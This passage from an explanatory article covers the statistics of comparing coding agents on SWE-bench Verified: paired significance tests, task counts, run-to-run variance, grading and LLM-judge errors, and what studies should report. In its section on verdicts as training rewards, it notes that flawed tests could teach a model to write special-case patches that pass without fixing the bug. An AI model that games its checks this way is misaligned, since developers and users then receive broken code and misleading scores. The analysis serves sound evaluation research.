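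Two agents that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely, because only the tasks on which their verdicts differ are evidence of which is better. For example, agents A and B might get the same verdict on 430 tasks and different verdicts on 70. If they are equally good, each of the 70 is like a coin toss, and the gap between their numbers of wins has a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4 tasks. By the usual 5% standard, a gap of more than 1.96 × √70 ≈ 16.4 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

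| Only A solves | Only B solves | Difference in score | Chance of a gap this large if they are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 34 | 0.4 points | 90% |
| 40 | 30 | 2.0 points | 28% |
| 44 | 26 | 3.6 points | 4% |
| 50 | 20 | 6.0 points | under 0.1% |

A therefore needs a lead of 18 tasks, or 3.6 points. It would need about 5 points if we knew only the two overall scores and treated them as independent.

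Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied the exact version of this test to the official leaderboard from July 2026. None of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries in the top 30 differed significantly. Neighbours typically disagreed on 61 tasks, and their scores were one task apart. On the original set of 2,294 tasks, where scores are much further apart, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

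The top ten entries on Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Liu and colleagues removed the tasks on which the leaders agreed, which widened the spread of the top 30 scores from 8.8 to 18.7 points. The statistical test still did not distinguish any entry from its neighbours in the ranking, because it already ignored those tasks.

A researcher can work out beforehand how many tasks a comparison needs. If the agents disagree on a share d of the tasks and their true success rates differ by Δ, a formula from Li gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

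n ≈ 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

With d = 0.14, as in the example of 70 tasks, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 430 tasks, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,740. Verified has 500 tasks, which is enough to detect a 5-point difference but far too few to detect a 2-point one.

### Repeated runs

The same agent can also score differently when it repeats the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this with three models in two scaffolds, each at two temperature settings. They ran all 500 tasks ten times for each combination, producing 60,000 trajectories. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the combinations. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, partly because small rounding differences can still change which token the model picks.

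The standard deviation between runs was typically σ = 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points between two agents, each needs about this many runs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

That is 9 runs each for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

Running an agent more times doesn't make up for testing it on few tasks. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the simpler of the two scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. One run's score has a standard error of 2.2 points as an estimate of the agent's success rate on similar tasks. Unlimited runs would reduce this only to about 1.9 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs help more for comparing two agents on these particular 500 tasks.

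Random variation between runs also makes neighbours on the leaderboard look more different than they are. Two runs of the same Qwen Code release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, as described earlier, which would be 61 out of 500. Neighbours in the top 30 typically disagree on the same number of tasks.

Small subsets are even riskier. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68% on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the HAL leaderboard's 50-task version. One run cost about $913 and the other about $1,790, so chance may not be the only reason their scores differed.

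### How grading errors distort a comparison

Wrong verdicts do more than add noise. Let a be the chance that a wrong patch passes and b the chance that a right one fails. An agent that writes correct patches for a share p of tasks will then get an observed score of:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for two agents, the first a cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

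q₁ − q₂ = (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂)

If two agents have true rates of 70% and 60%, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, their observed scores are 72% and 66%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 6. The better agent still leads, but detecting the smaller difference takes about 2.8 times as many tasks.

If the error rates differ, the formula becomes:

q₁ − q₂ = (1 − a₂ − b₂)(p₁ − p₂) + (a₁ − a₂)(1 − p₁) − (b₁ − b₂)p₁

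The worse agent can now score higher. Suppose wrong patches pass 10% of the time for the better agent and 40% for the worse one, with b = 0.1 for both. The better agent then scores 66% and the worse one 70%. Adding more tasks would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

There is some evidence that error rates differ between real agents. Dong and colleagues ran the stronger tests from Yu, Cao and colleagues on the top 30 entries. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. The rates varied by more than chance would explain, with a spread of about 2 points. For an agent that scores 78%, an error rate 2 points higher would inflate the score by about 1.6 points, several times the usual gap between neighbouring entries.

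After the correction, 5 agents were statistically tied with the leader, down from 23. The correction also reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. But removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was probably noise both before and after the correction.

The effect is much larger when a language model replaces the tests. With the median error rates in the first table, 1 − a − b is 0.21 for GPT-5 mini and 0.38 for GPT-6 Sol. If those rates were the same for every agent, the judges would understate the improvement in new versions. But the judges accept more wrong patches from stronger agents, which can exaggerate an improvement. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points, too small to be sure of, while all three judges showed a clear gain of 10 to 16 points.

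Li examined 20 such version changes with three judges, making 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the judge found a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive. In three others, the judge missed a significant improvement that the tests had detected.

An obvious remedy is to measure a and b on the old version and use them to correct the new one's score:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

This made the comparison worse in 59 of the 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The new version had different error rates, and dividing by a number like 0.21 multiplies any mistake almost fivefold. Correcting a Verified score with false-pass rates measured on other agents could go wrong in the same way.

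### The verdict as a training reward

Developers also train agents with such verdicts, usually on other tasks so that Verified remains a fair test. They can let a model attempt many tasks, then train it to imitate the trajectories whose patches pass. They can also use reinforcement learning, which gives the model a reward of 1 for a patch that passes and 0 for one that fails, and makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely.

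Al-Haque and Johnson took their tasks from a collection of this kind, CoderForge-Preview. It contains 258,000 trajectories, and an attempt counts as successful only if its patch passes all the tests. On 82% of the tasks in their study, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Some reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at one task, so a task where every attempt gets the same reward provides no training signal.

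Grading errors weaken this signal by the same factor as before, 1 − a − b, because a right patch earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. Random errors would mainly slow training, but false passes often follow a pattern. The imagined kernS patch that handles only the input in the issue would earn full reward every time, and a model trained on many such rewards could learn to write special cases.

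Bjarnason and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with DeepSWE-preview, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. In that scaffold, at the recommended temperatures, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% on Verified and DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B did better, with 22.3% against 19.2%. The benefit of training therefore depended on temperature, which many papers mention only in passing.

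A higher score after such training is also weaker evidence of better programming than it looks, because the reward and the test fail to detect the same flaws. A review by maintainers, like METR's, would show whether the patches had improved in other ways.

### What a study should report

The most useful data to publish are the verdicts for every task and run, together with the patches. Liu and colleagues could do their whole analysis without running a model, because SWE-bench publishes the verdicts. The patches let others apply stronger tests later.

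A study should also name the model, the scaffold and its version in machine-readable form. Only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions that Liu and colleagues collected had a single usable model label. Liu and colleagues also recommend deciding before the experiment whether a timeout counts as a failure, and reporting the number of missing verdicts next to the score.

To compare two agents, readers need to know how many tasks each agent solved that the other didn't. In the 44-to-26 example, the result would read "A leads by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 6.9". Readers couldn't calculate that interval from the scores of 80.0% and 76.4% alone. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) credits Miller (2024) with setting out these methods for language models.

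When the budget allows several runs, the average alone doesn't show how dependable the agent is. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time. Over five attempts, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The second figure matters most to someone who plans to merge patches without review.

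Checking the verdicts takes more work. Reviewers should examine a random sample of passing and failing patches from every agent in the comparison, without knowing which agent wrote a patch or whether it passed. The study can then give separate error rates for each agent. A language model can't replace much of this work. In Li's simulations with 80 tasks, adding a model's answers to the reliable labels narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions only from 14.9 to 14.2 points.

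Leaderboards could list groups of agents instead of ranks. Liu and colleagues divide the top 30 entries into groups, starting a new one whenever an entry is significantly worse than the best in the current group. This gives three groups, of 8, 12 and 10 entries. If they correct for the number of comparisons, they get only two, of 19 and 11, so a leaderboard would have to state whether it applied the correction.
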